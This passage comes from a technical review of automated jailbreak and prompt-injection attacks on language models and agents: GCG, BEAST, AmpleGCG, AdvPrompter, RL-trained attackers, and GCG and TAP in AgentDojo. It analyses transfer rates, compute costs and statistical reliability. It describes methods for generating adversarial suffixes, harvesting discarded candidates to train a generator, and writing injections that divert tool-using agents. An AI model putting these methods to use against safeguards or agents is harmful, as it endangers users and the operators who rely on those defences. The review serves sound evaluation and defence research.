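The wider beam improved results on new requests, by 20 points on Vicuna-13B, and the drop from search requests to new requests stayed about the same. Over this small range, BEAST shows no sign of overfitting to its search requests. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because each figure for the search requests comes from only 20 trials (two suffixes with ten requests each).

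GCG's universal suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, while BEAST scored 84% even with five tries per request. This 14-point gap in cross-prompt transfer could come from BEAST's shorter search, its smaller set of search requests, the algorithm itself or a different version of Vicuna. GCG used 25 search requests and BEAST used ten. A full GCG run on 25 requests and one model needs up to 6.4 million forward passes to score its candidates, while BEAST needs about 88,000 for ten requests at its default length of 40 tokens.

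BEAST also needs more than its advertised one minute to search for universal suffixes. Sadasivan and colleagues give no times for these runs, but if time grows in proportion to the number of requests, a full run on ten requests would take nearly half an hour on Vicuna-7B.

### BEAST on new models

To test transfer between models, the team optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, using the first 25 AdvBench requests. The team seems to have made one suffix per request, since each published example has a different one. The suffixes succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 96% to Vicuna-13B. The team then tried them on three other models.

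| Target model | Successes out of 25 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 88% | 69% to 97% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10 | 40% | 21% to 61% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 12% | 3% to 31% |

The ICML paper's text gives the Mistral figure as 8%, but its table gives 88%. The 8% is almost certainly a misprint, since it is far below the 43% that Mistral scored with no suffix.

The intervals are a calculation from the published counts, and they show how little 25 requests can settle. Suppose the 25 requests are a random sample from a large pool. For three successes, the lower limit $p_L$ is the true success rate at which three or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally unlikely:

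$$P(X \ge 3 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 3 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in 25 independent trials. Solving these gives about 3% and 31%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the simpler textbook formula, which relies on having a large sample. For three successes in 25, it would give an interval from below zero to 25%. They actually prefer another method, the Wilson interval, because exact intervals tend to be too wide. Wilson's method gives 4% to 30% here, so the choice hardly matters.

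Even these wide intervals leave out some uncertainty. The 25 requests were the first in the collection, not a random sample, and another run of BEAST would have produced different suffixes.

Suffixes made on Vicuna worked as well on Mistral as suffixes that BEAST made on Mistral itself in two minutes, but much of this success may be due to Mistral's weak refusals. Mistral answered 43% of 100 requests with no suffix. The transfer test used only the first 25 of these requests, and the paper gives no separate no-suffix figure for them. If they were typical, Mistral would have answered about 11 without any attack, and the suffixes would account for roughly 11 of the 22 successes. That would still be substantial transfer, since the suffixes would have overcome about four in five of the refusals.

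The GPT-4-Turbo result is much weaker. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how often either GPT model complied without a suffix. Zou and colleagues measured a no-suffix rate of 8% for an earlier GPT-4, using different requests and a single try at each. If GPT-4-Turbo complied at the same rate, three or more successes out of 25 would occur by chance about a third of the time, even if the suffixes had no effect.

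One of the three successes may not be harmful. In the paper's GPT-4-Turbo example, the suffix includes a request to replace hacking instructions with basketball statistics, and the model agrees to write a guide irrelevant to hacking. The judge counts such a reply as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase.

The result on GPT-3.5-Turbo is better evidence. The 40% success rate and the lower end of its interval are both far above the 1.8% that Zou and colleagues found when they tested an earlier version of the model with no suffix in the prompt.

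### Why the results cannot be subtracted

GPT-3.5 is the closest the two papers come to a shared closed target. GCG's four-model suffix scored 47.4% on it and BEAST's suffixes scored 40%. This gap of about seven points is too small to show that the faster method transfers less well, since sampling error alone means BEAST's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 61%. The comparison also has other problems that a larger sample would not fix.

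Zou and colleagues tested GCG's suffix on requests that weren't used to create it, while the BEAST team apparently tested its suffixes only on the requests they were made for, which should favour BEAST. Among closed models, Zou and colleagues attacked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while BEAST's stronger target was GPT-4 Turbo. A lower score on a later model could mean a weaker attack or better safety training.

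The papers also differ in the number of tries per request. Zou and colleagues made the GPT models' replies as predictable as possible and scored one per request, while BEAST counted a request as successful if at least one of five replies contained no refusal phrase. BEAST's 40% on GPT-3.5-Turbo represents ten successful requests out of 25, so anywhere from 10 to 50 of the 125 replies (8% to 40%) could have lacked a refusal phrase.

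Chouldechova and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Another team had compared GCG with a method that only varies the settings for sampling replies, and reported success rates on Llama-2-13B of 31% for GCG and 89% for the simpler method. However, GCG had one reply per request, while the simpler method had 392. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

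Finally, the two papers may judge success differently. Zou and colleagues count a reply as a success if it makes a reasonable attempt at the request, and add that this may take human judgement. Sadasivan and colleagues attribute their refusal-phrase method to Zou and colleagues, so the methods may differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest. Even a shared judge can be more accurate on one model than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

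BEAST's compute advantage over GCG is also smaller when one GCG suffix is reused across many requests. GCG's search on two models takes up to 12.8 million forward passes, but the resulting suffix serves all 388 requests, so the search takes up to about 33,000 passes per request. If BEAST kept its default settings, it used about 17,600 passes per request on the same two models, or about half as many.

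Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement from red teaming that serves as an existence proof, where one clear example is enough. BEAST's transfer results are an existence proof that a fast, gradient-free search can produce suffixes that work on new requests and on at least some other models. They don't show whether the faster search reduces transfer, or by how much. Sadasivan and colleagues ran GCG for the direct attacks but not for the transfer tests, so neither paper contains the comparison needed to tell. GCG's published transfer figures are also an unreliable baseline for BEAST, because independent teams have since failed to reproduce some of GCG's transfer results.

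## Generators trained to write attack prompts

GCG and BEAST must search again for every request unless the attacker settles for a universal suffix. An attacker can instead train a language model, called a generator, to write the suffixes. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained generator can write a suffix for a request outside its training data in seconds. If the suffixes also transfer, the attacker seems to get both speed and transferability. Later work followed the pattern of two generators from April 2024, AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter.

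### AmpleGCG learns from suffixes that GCG discards

A GCG run scores hundreds of thousands of suffixes and returns one. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, also tried the rest. Of 30 requests to Llama-2-7B, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20%, while at least one candidate worked for 77%. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 93% and 100%.

A lower loss makes a suffix more likely to work, but the suffix with the lowest loss often fails. The loss is summed over the whole target phrase, and in the failures Liao and Sun examined, most of it came from the first token. Suppose one suffix gives the first token of a ten-token phrase a probability of 0.05 and each later token 0.99, for a loss of about 3.1. Another gives the first token 0.6 and each later token 0.7, for a loss of about 3.7. GCG selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, but the model will nearly always start with a different word,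 probably the beginning of a refusal, and continue refusing.

AmpleGCG turns the discarded suffixes into training data:

1. Run GCG separately on 445 AdvBench requests and keep every candidate.
2. Try the candidates on the model, and keep those that two judges both count as jailbreaks.
3. Choose up to 200 working suffixes per request, spread across different levels of loss.
4. Fine-tune Llama-2-7B to write such a suffix when given the request.

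The trained generator produces 200 varied suffixes for a request in about four seconds. Liao and Sun tested it against Llama-2-Chat on 100 requests that were not in the generator's training data.

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | ASR | Time for all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one universal search | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
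| GCG, one universal search | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The first two rows make GCG look worse than it is. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests because separate GCG searches had already failed on them, so those searches could score 44% at most. The universal search is a better comparison. In six hours it produced 257 suffixes that together broke 94% of requests, only five points below AmpleGCG. AmpleGCG's times also leave out its training, which would require about 543 hours of GCG on one A100 (445 requests at 1.22 hours each), plus fine-tuning.

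Transfer is a better argument for the generator. Trained on Llama 2 suffixes and given 100 tries, AmpleGCG broke Vicuna-7B on 57% of requests, compared with 19% for the universal search with 257 tries. On Mistral-7B, the universal search did slightly better, 93% to 87%. Suffixes made on Vicuna never broke Llama 2, whether they came from GCG or from 100 tries with AmpleGCG.

To attack closed models, Liao and Sun trained a version of their generator on suffixes that worked on four Vicuna and Guanaco models at once, and tested it on 50 requests. With 200 tries, it succeeded on 92% of requests to a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 56% for 140 suffixes from a universal search on the same four models. On GPT-4, it succeeded on 6% with 200 tries and 12% with 400. The paper's headline figure of 99% on GPT-3.5 comes from adding a compliant phrase to the end of each suffix. That figure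 can't be exact, since 49 successes out of 50 would be 98% and 50 would be 100%.

### AdvPrompter alternates between searching and training

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) uses no GCG data. Its generator also starts as Llama-2-7B, but it learns to write readable suffixes from examples it generates during training.

In the search step, the generator proposes 48 next tokens for each of four partial suffixes. The program scores the results by target-string loss plus a penalty for unnatural text, then picks four to extend, favouring low scores. BEAST works similarly but takes its proposals from the target model. The loss gives the most weight to the first token of the target string, which addresses the weakness that Liao and Sun found in GCG. In the training step, the program fine-tunes the generator on the best suffixes so far, so that the next search starts with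 better proposals. The program makes ten passes through 312 requests and requires the target model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

Training took 16 hours 12 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter target and about 20 hours for a 13-billion one, on two A100s. Generating each new suffix then took one or two seconds. The table gives results on 104 unseen requests, with a universal GCG suffix search for comparison.

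| Target | AdvPrompter, 1 try | AdvPrompter, 10 tries | Universal GCG, 1 try | Universal GCG, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 36.7% | 82.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 67.5% | 29.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 46.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

With a separate search for each request and one suffix per request, GCG succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 24% on Llama 2. Both reusable methods had much lower single-try success rates. Paulus and colleagues raised the generator's ten-try success rate on Llama 2 from 7.7% to 46.1% by first training it on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B.

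These figures come from checking responses for refusal phrases. Paulus and colleagues also used a GPT-4 judge that gives partial credit, and concluded that the methods ranked in the same order. But the order changed for single attempts on Mistral, where AdvPrompter fell to 35.1% and universal GCG to 41.4%.

In the transfer test, a generator trained on Vicuna-13B attacked 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It beat the universal suffixes with one try, and by more with ten. AdvPrompter did less well in a later test in *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which counted an attack as successful only if two judges agreed. Its success rate was 4% on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, compared with 16% and 20% for AmpleGCG with 200 tries. Both AmpleGCG authors took part in this later test, so it was not independent.

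### When training pays for itself

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, put the set-up time for AdvPrompter at 22 hours and a GCG search at 16 minutes per request. If $S$ is the training time, $g$ the time per GCG search and $w$ the time the generator needs per request, training breaks even after

$$N = \frac{S}{g - w}$$

requests. With $S$ at 1,320 minutes, $g$ at 16 and $w$ at a few seconds, $N$ is about 83.

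That counts failed and successful attacks equally. In the same comparison, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B is 99.1% and AdvPrompter's is 84.6% with ten tries, so the two methods become equally efficient per success at about 97 requests. On Llama 2, where GCG succeeds 23.7% of the time and AdvPrompter 7.7%, that point is at about 254 requests.

The faster the search, the more requests a generator must handle to make up for its training time. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds per GCG step on a newer card, the H100, or about 11 minutes for 500 steps. If training took as long as before, AdvPrompter would need about 120 requests to save time overall compared with GCG at that speed. Compared with BEAST, at one minute per request, it would need about 1,320, more than twice the number in AdvBench.

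AmpleGCG's training data required GCG runs on 445 requests, so training the generator cannot save time over running GCG separately unless the attacker has more than 445 new requests. Someone who downloads a trained generator avoids these initial runs, but will need new ones if its suffixes fail against a new target and the generator has to be retrained.

Later generators were trained without GCG data but still took a lot of compute. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, trained ADV-LLM by alternating beam search and fine-tuning for five rounds. Training took 1.5 to 2 days on eight A100s for each source model, or 288 to 384 GPU-hours, enough for roughly 240 to 310 GCG runs at Liao and Sun's GCG speed. ADV-LLM also starts from a human-written suffix opening, with a target phrase matched to each model's usual style.

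### How much comes from extra tries

Trying 200 suffixes raises the attack success rate (ASR) even if the generator is no better than the search it replaced. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of extra tries by testing generators with one try and with 50. They used a GPT-4 judge that counted an attack as successful only if the answer was detailed and useful.

| Generator and source model | Target | 1 try | 50 tries |
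|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG, Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 17% | 75% |
| AmpleGCG, Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 23% |
| AmpleGCG, Llama 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 3% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | 27% | 99% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 49% |

AmpleGCG has almost no single-try transfer here, though Sun and colleagues tested the version trained on Llama 2 alone, not the four-model version built for closed targets. ADV-LLM also had an advantage because it was trained on all 520 AdvBench requests used in the test, so its scores show transfer to new models but not to new requests. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. The 49% on GPT-4 Turbo rises to 91% when judged by a safety classifier and 100% when judged by refusal phrases.

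Beetham and colleagues in effect ran a control without attack training, in which ordinary GPT-2 continued each request and they tried up to 100 continuations. This broke Vicuna-7B on 97% of requests, compared with 99% for AdvPrompter with 100 tries. With one try, GPT-2 succeeded on 13% and AdvPrompter on 27%. On Llama 2, GPT-2 succeeded on only 4% of requests with 100 tries.

Vicuna is evidently so easy to break that repeated sampling hides most of the benefit of training. The 97% figure is probably also too high, because the judge only checked for refusals and a continuation can make the request harmless. But AdvPrompter's results on Vicuna have the same problem.

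Extra tries against a closed model not only use GPU time but also send more harmful requests to the company that runs the model, up to 200 for a generator that needs 200 tries. Even with 200 tries, success is limited. Kumar and colleagues trained a generator on about 100 times as many GCG suffixes as AmpleGCG used, with stricter filtering, and its success rate was 12% on GPT-4 and 18% on GPT-4o. Adding a compliant phrase raised the GPT-4 rate to 22%. Against Llama 2 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful internal activations, the generator succeeded on 10 of 520 requests.

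### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to write prompts by rewarding successful attacks. Paulus and colleagues tried this for AdvPrompter and couldn't get an effective attacker, but later groups did. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports success rates that kept rising through training, and *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) reports a 69% success rate on GPT-4 for a small generator, with several tries per request.

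How well these generators transfer depends heavily on the model they train against. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained one to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation. When trained against Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded 91% of the time on that model and 42% on others. When trained against gpt-oss-20b, a harder target, it succeeded 80% of the time on that model and 72% on others. Training against an easy target seems to reinforce tricks that work only on that target. Training against several models may also help, and *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) credits this for Jailbreak-R1's good transfer.

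*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports some of the highest transfer rates to closed models. Prompts developed on Qwen3-8B worked on 64% of requests to o4-mini and 71% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2% and 3% for GCG and 19% and 27% for PAIR. The test reused prompts that had already succeeded on Qwen3-8B, which tends to raise the rates. Both targets date from 2025, and there appear to be no published transfer rates for trained jailbreak generators on the newest closed models, such as GPT-6.

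The nearest evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to divert an AI agent from its task. These attacks can succeed without making the agent answer a request it would normally refuse, so their success rates are weak evidence about jailbreaks, but the training problem is similar. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found that a small attacker model trained directly against GPT-5.6 Terra never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They trained it first against GPT-5 nano, then against the tougher GPT-5.6 Luna, and finally against Terra. They then tested it on other models without training it further.

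| Target | 1 try | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (trained on) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before training, the same attacker scored zero with ten tries on each of the five new models except Muse Spark, where it scored 0.2%. Training therefore accounted for nearly all the success, unlike in the GPT-2 test on Vicuna. Transfer was weaker when both the task and the model were new. On GPT-6 Luna, the success rate with ten tries was 80% for the coding tasks used in training and 15% for shopping tasks.

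OpenAI's GPT-Red, built mainly for prompt injection, used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that attackers trained against a fixed defender worked well mainly against that defender, so they trained the attacker and defenders together. When an early version attacked nine models, prompts that broke one often failed on the rest, which they take as a sign that it had learned to find each model's own weaknesses. Such an attacker can work on many models even if its individual prompts don't transfer, but it has to query each new target.

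Smaller projects also have training overhead. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports about 15 hours per pass through the training data. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning typically takes around 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. When *AutoPI* (2026) spreads training time over the attempts made in its tests, the method of Yin and colleagues rises from 1.8 to at least 4.7 GPU-seconds per attempt. AutoPI's own search, which needs no training, takes 0.6.

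## Independent tests of transfer to other models

Most published transfer rates come from teams testing their own attacks. They choose the source models, the targets and the suffix to report, and each choice can make an attack look better than it would in an independent test. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models, including several kinds that Zou and colleagues had not tried as transfer targets. The suffixes often failed, and whether they worked depended heavily on how developers had trained the target.

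### GCG on 13 open models

Seven of the 13 models, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had learned to refuse by imitating example conversations. The other six (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) had also gone through preference tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. People usually make these comparisons, but Starling's came from another language model.

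Meade and colleagues used GCG's standard settings of 20 tokens and 512 candidates per step, but let each run last up to 24 hours. They made three suffixes for every source model or group of models, each optimised on 25 requests. They took the requests from a more varied subset of AdvBench because 25 of the original instructions contain the word "bomb". They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

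The team reported how much each suffix raised the success rate:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}})$$

This measure subtracts the requests that a model would have answered anyway, which probably account for much of BEAST's high score on Mistral. Setting negative values to zero raises the averages slightly, so if anything the measure favours the attack. The team also tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search, so only the model was new. This makes the test easier than the one Zou and colleagues ran on closed models.

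Even so, suffixes from the source groups that had worked best for Zou and colleagues (Vicuna alone, and Vicuna with Guanaco) produced no average increase in attack success on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the newer Starling model. They did better on models without preference tuning. Suffixes from two of the three source groups transferred somewhat to MPT-7B, and the Vicuna suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5 resisted some of the suffixes even though it had no preference tuning.

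Meade and colleagues used all six preference-tuned models as sources and found that suffixes made on one well-defended model did not transfer consistently to others. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two models come from the same developer and differ mainly in size.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer because the search had already failed on the source model. The three suffixes made on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of 4 percentage points. Two of them never worked, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests. The failure to transfer from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B is better evidence, because the search had partly succeeded on the source model. In a separate check, the Llama-2-7B suffixes worked on an average of half the requests used in their search, but they did not work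 on the larger model.

The 13 models differ in much besides preference tuning, including their base models and training data. To reduce these differences, Meade and colleagues trained the unaligned version of Llama-2-7B on replies from the preference-tuned version. The resulting copy refused almost as well as the original. Across five sets of harmful requests, it gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the original. But GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of the search, while the original was slow and difficult to break. So a low rate of harmful replies to plain requests does not reliably predict how a model will respond to suffixes.

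But preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI used it on GPT-3.5, and GCG suffixes still transfer to that model. Meade and colleagues reproduced that result but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT replies may matter more in this case than the type of safety training. Ball and colleagues examine the models' internals for a more general explanation of which suffixes transfer.

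Transfer to new requests was much more dependable, at least on models without preference tuning. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes on four such models with 25 AdvBench requests that the search hadn't used. On all four, the suffixes raised success by more than they had on the search requests. They also worked on requests from different areas, such as hate speech and tax fraud. The gains were smaller on the Q-Harm set, but one of the team's examples from it is a question about which country Dutch people live in, and a suffix can't raise the rate of harmful answers to a question like that.

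### Reliability and one-suffix results

Meade and colleagues claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. They say that most runs fail to produce a good suffix, and that a suffix that works on one new model usually fails on most others. This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' results, because a few good suffixes can exist even if a typical run misses them.

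To check their code, the team also repeated Zou and colleagues' test of how well universal suffixes work on new requests to the same model, using the same type of judge. They ran each search three times.

| Model | Zou and colleagues, one suffix | Repeat, best of three | Repeat, average of three | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 19.8 |

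On Vicuna, the best suffix came close to the original result, but the average did not. The individual results can be worked out from the best score, the average and the standard deviation. If the team used the usual sample formula for the standard deviation, the three Llama 2 suffixes worked on about 60%, 33% and 21% of new requests, and the three Vicuna suffixes on about 93%, 81% and 53%. Someone who ran GCG only once on Llama 2 could have published any of the three Llama 2 figures.

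So did Zou and colleagues get lucky with 84%? Three runs can't settle it. The standard prediction interval for one more suffix, given $n$ earlier ones with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

For three runs, $t_2$ is 4.3 at the 95% level, so the interval for Llama 2 is 38 ± 98 percentage points, which covers every possible result. Meade and colleagues attribute the gap to the random choice of the 25 search requests, another source of variation that a single run can't show.

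Luck on this scale also affects the comparison between fast and slow searches. On new requests to Vicuna-7B, GCG's universal suffix led BEAST's by 14 points. If suffixes from both methods vary with a standard deviation of about 20 points, then even if the methods are equally good, one suffix from each will differ by 14 points or more over half the time. Detecting a true difference of 14 points with 80% power would take roughly 32 suffixes from each method. Testing one suffix on more requests would only measure that suffix more precisely.

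Meade and colleagues' own negative results have the same weakness where they rest on three runs. If one run in four produced a transferable suffix, three runs would still produce none 42% of the time. The finding for Llama-2-7B is firmer because the team also made 57 suffixes, from 19 source groups, without using that model in the search, and saw almost no transfer to it.

An attacker needs only one suffix that works on the target model and can repeat the search until it finds one. If a fraction $p$ of runs succeed, this takes $1/p$ runs on average, so a method that succeeds a tenth as often but runs a hundred times faster would still find one sooner on average. But the attacker can't identify the working suffix from its success on the source model, and testing each candidate on a closed target exposes the failed attempts to the company that runs it.

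### GCG and TAP on agents that use tools

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) evaluated GCG and TAP with the same prompt-injection test. The targets were agents with access to tools such as email or banking software, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

The tests ran in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with fake inboxes, bank accounts, travel bookings and chat channels. AgentDojo is useful here because its code checks whether money moved or a file disappeared, so nobody has to decide whether a reply counts as harmful.

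Hofer and colleagues took five ordinary user tasks and four malicious ones from each of the four settings and combined them into 80 pairs. For each pair, they ran every attack four times from different starting points and tried each finished injection six times, giving up to 1,920 trials per method and model. Repeating the attacks shows how much results vary by chance between runs, as Meade and colleagues had recommended.

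GCG optimised 15 tokens before the malicious instruction and 15 after it, over 800 steps with 256 candidates each. TAP used GPT-5 to write the injections and GPT-5 mini to score the agent's responses. The single-task version of each attack produced a separate injection for every pair. The universal version searched for one wrapper that would work when placed around any malicious instruction, using 18 training pairs from three of the settings.

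| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 21.9 |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 0.6 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 2.4 |

TAP, the faster method, succeeded nearly twice as often as universal GCG on this small open model, without needing its weights. In the simulated office suite, however, universal GCG did as well or better.

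A universal injection takes longer to find than a single-task one, but it can be reused for every task. For GCG, the universal search takes as long as $21.9/1.5 = 14.6$ single-task searches, so it saves time from the 15th task onwards. For TAP, it takes as long as $2.4/0.6 = 4$, so the two approaches take equal time at four tasks. Universal and single-task attacks succeeded about equally often, so measuring time per success barely changes these break-even points. Over all 80 pairs, single-task GCG needs 120 hours and universal GCG 21.9, while single-task TAP needs 48 hours and universal TAP 2.4. Universal GCG is faster than single-task TAP for more than about 36 tasks, but its success rate is roughly half TAP's.

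These times come from one Nvidia H200 card and leave out the computation for GPT-5, which ran on OpenAI's servers. TAP also stops when its evaluator rates an injection as a success, but only 52% of the injections it rated as successes on Qwen3-4B worked. Some searches therefore probably ended too early, which would have reduced both the running time and the success rate.

TAP's advantage also depended on which model wrote the injections. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, single-task TAP's rate fell from 44.6% to 36.6%, still well ahead of GCG's. Universal TAP's rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. Writing one injection for many situations requires a very capable attacker model, so the comparison partly measures GPT-5's skill at this.

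### Random tokens did as well as gradients

Hofer and colleagues also ran GCG without the gradient. The program picked replacement tokens at random, then scored the candidates and kept the best one as usual. Across two of the four settings, this version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. It found at least one working injection in four runs for 67% of the pairs, compared with 50% for ordinary GCG.

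If the gradient adds so little, the attack succeeds mainly by scoring hundreds of candidates at each step and keeping the best. This fits Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where a small model with possibly no skill at ranking candidates still sped up GCG without lowering success on Llama 2. It also means that BEAST's lack of a gradient is little reason to expect worse suffixes. However, the test covers only direct attacks on one model, so random proposals could still transfer better or worse than gradient ones.

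### Injections on new tasks and new models

At most 18 of the 80 pairs appeared in the universal searches, so most of the universal results already involve some transfer to new tasks. The hardest test is the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues left out of training entirely. TAP's success rate there was about 21% averaged across models. It was zero on GPT-5, so if the average gives the two models equal weight, the rate on Qwen3-4B was about 42%, barely below TAP's overall rate on that model. The success rate of GCG's universal injections fell more on new tasks, which suggests that they were fitted more closely to the training contexts.

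TAP's wrappers are ordinary sentences, and many of those that worked on Qwen were written as orders from someone in authority. Such an order fits a travel booking as well as a bank statement. This approach mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked there looked like a normal part of the document or a necessary step in the user's task, which tied them to particular kinds of task. That may be why none of them transferred to travel tasks.

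Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 of the task pairs.

| Target | GCG, single-task | GCG, universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

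The injections kept much of their success on Qwen models up to about 60 times larger but almost none on models from other developers, so size alone can't explain the difference. Universal injections also kept more of their original success rate than single-task injections did, 76% versus 40% on Qwen3-32B. Searching over several tasks seems to help injections transfer to new models as well as new tasks.

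The Qwen figures look better than an attacker should expect, partly because the test left out injections that failed on the source model. GCG's average success on Qwen3-4B was 23.0%, while the selected single-task injections scored 61.3%. If the rejected injections also failed on other models, the 24.7% success rate on Qwen3-32B would drop to about 9% for an average GCG injection.

The other is that no baseline was subtracted. Each injection contains the malicious instruction in plain language, and when given that instruction by itself, Qwen3-4B followed it about 25% of the time in the chat setting and 20% in the banking setting. Larger Qwen models may do the same. Some of the apparent transfer of the optimisation could therefore be a shared tendency to follow any instruction, which a measure like ΔASR would have subtracted.

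The 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is also hard to interpret. It comes from hundreds of trials but at most four universal injections, one per run. GCG suffixes vary so much that a single lucky suffix could account for it.

TAP's results on GPT-5 do not belong in this table because TAP sent its trial injections to GPT-5 and used the replies to refine them, which GCG did not do. TAP's single-task and universal attacks succeeded 4.5% and 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for GCG. To compare transfer, Hofer and colleagues would have had to run TAP against Qwen3-4B only and then test the resulting injections on GPT-5.

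Injections often failed against GPT-5 because it asked for more details before acting, which gives no protection when the harmful request comes from the user. The low transfer of injections to GPT-5 is therefore only indirect evidence about how well jailbreak suffixes transfer.

### Jailbreak tests on commercial models

Direct evidence on jailbreaks mostly concerns older models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) refines GCG and tests one suffix, made on Vicuna-7B, against four commercial models. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were higher than GCG's but still low. *SALSA* (November 2026) still uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as its closed targets. High scores on GPT-3.5 have been easy to get since 2023 and are weak evidence of success on newer models.

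Using more varied source models might improve transfer. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) optimises suffixes on several open models at once with a gradient-free search. Its suffixes worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 51.2% of those to Gemini Pro. Adding source models that split text into different tokens raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 41 requests, in which case successes on GPT-4 rose from five to nine, a change that could easily be chance. Still, the result points to a limitation in Hofer and colleagues' transfer test, which used only one small source model, as they acknowledge.

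*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) compares transfer from GCG and TAP on jailbreaks themselves, and there the slower method did better.

| Target | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 17.0% | 9.5% |

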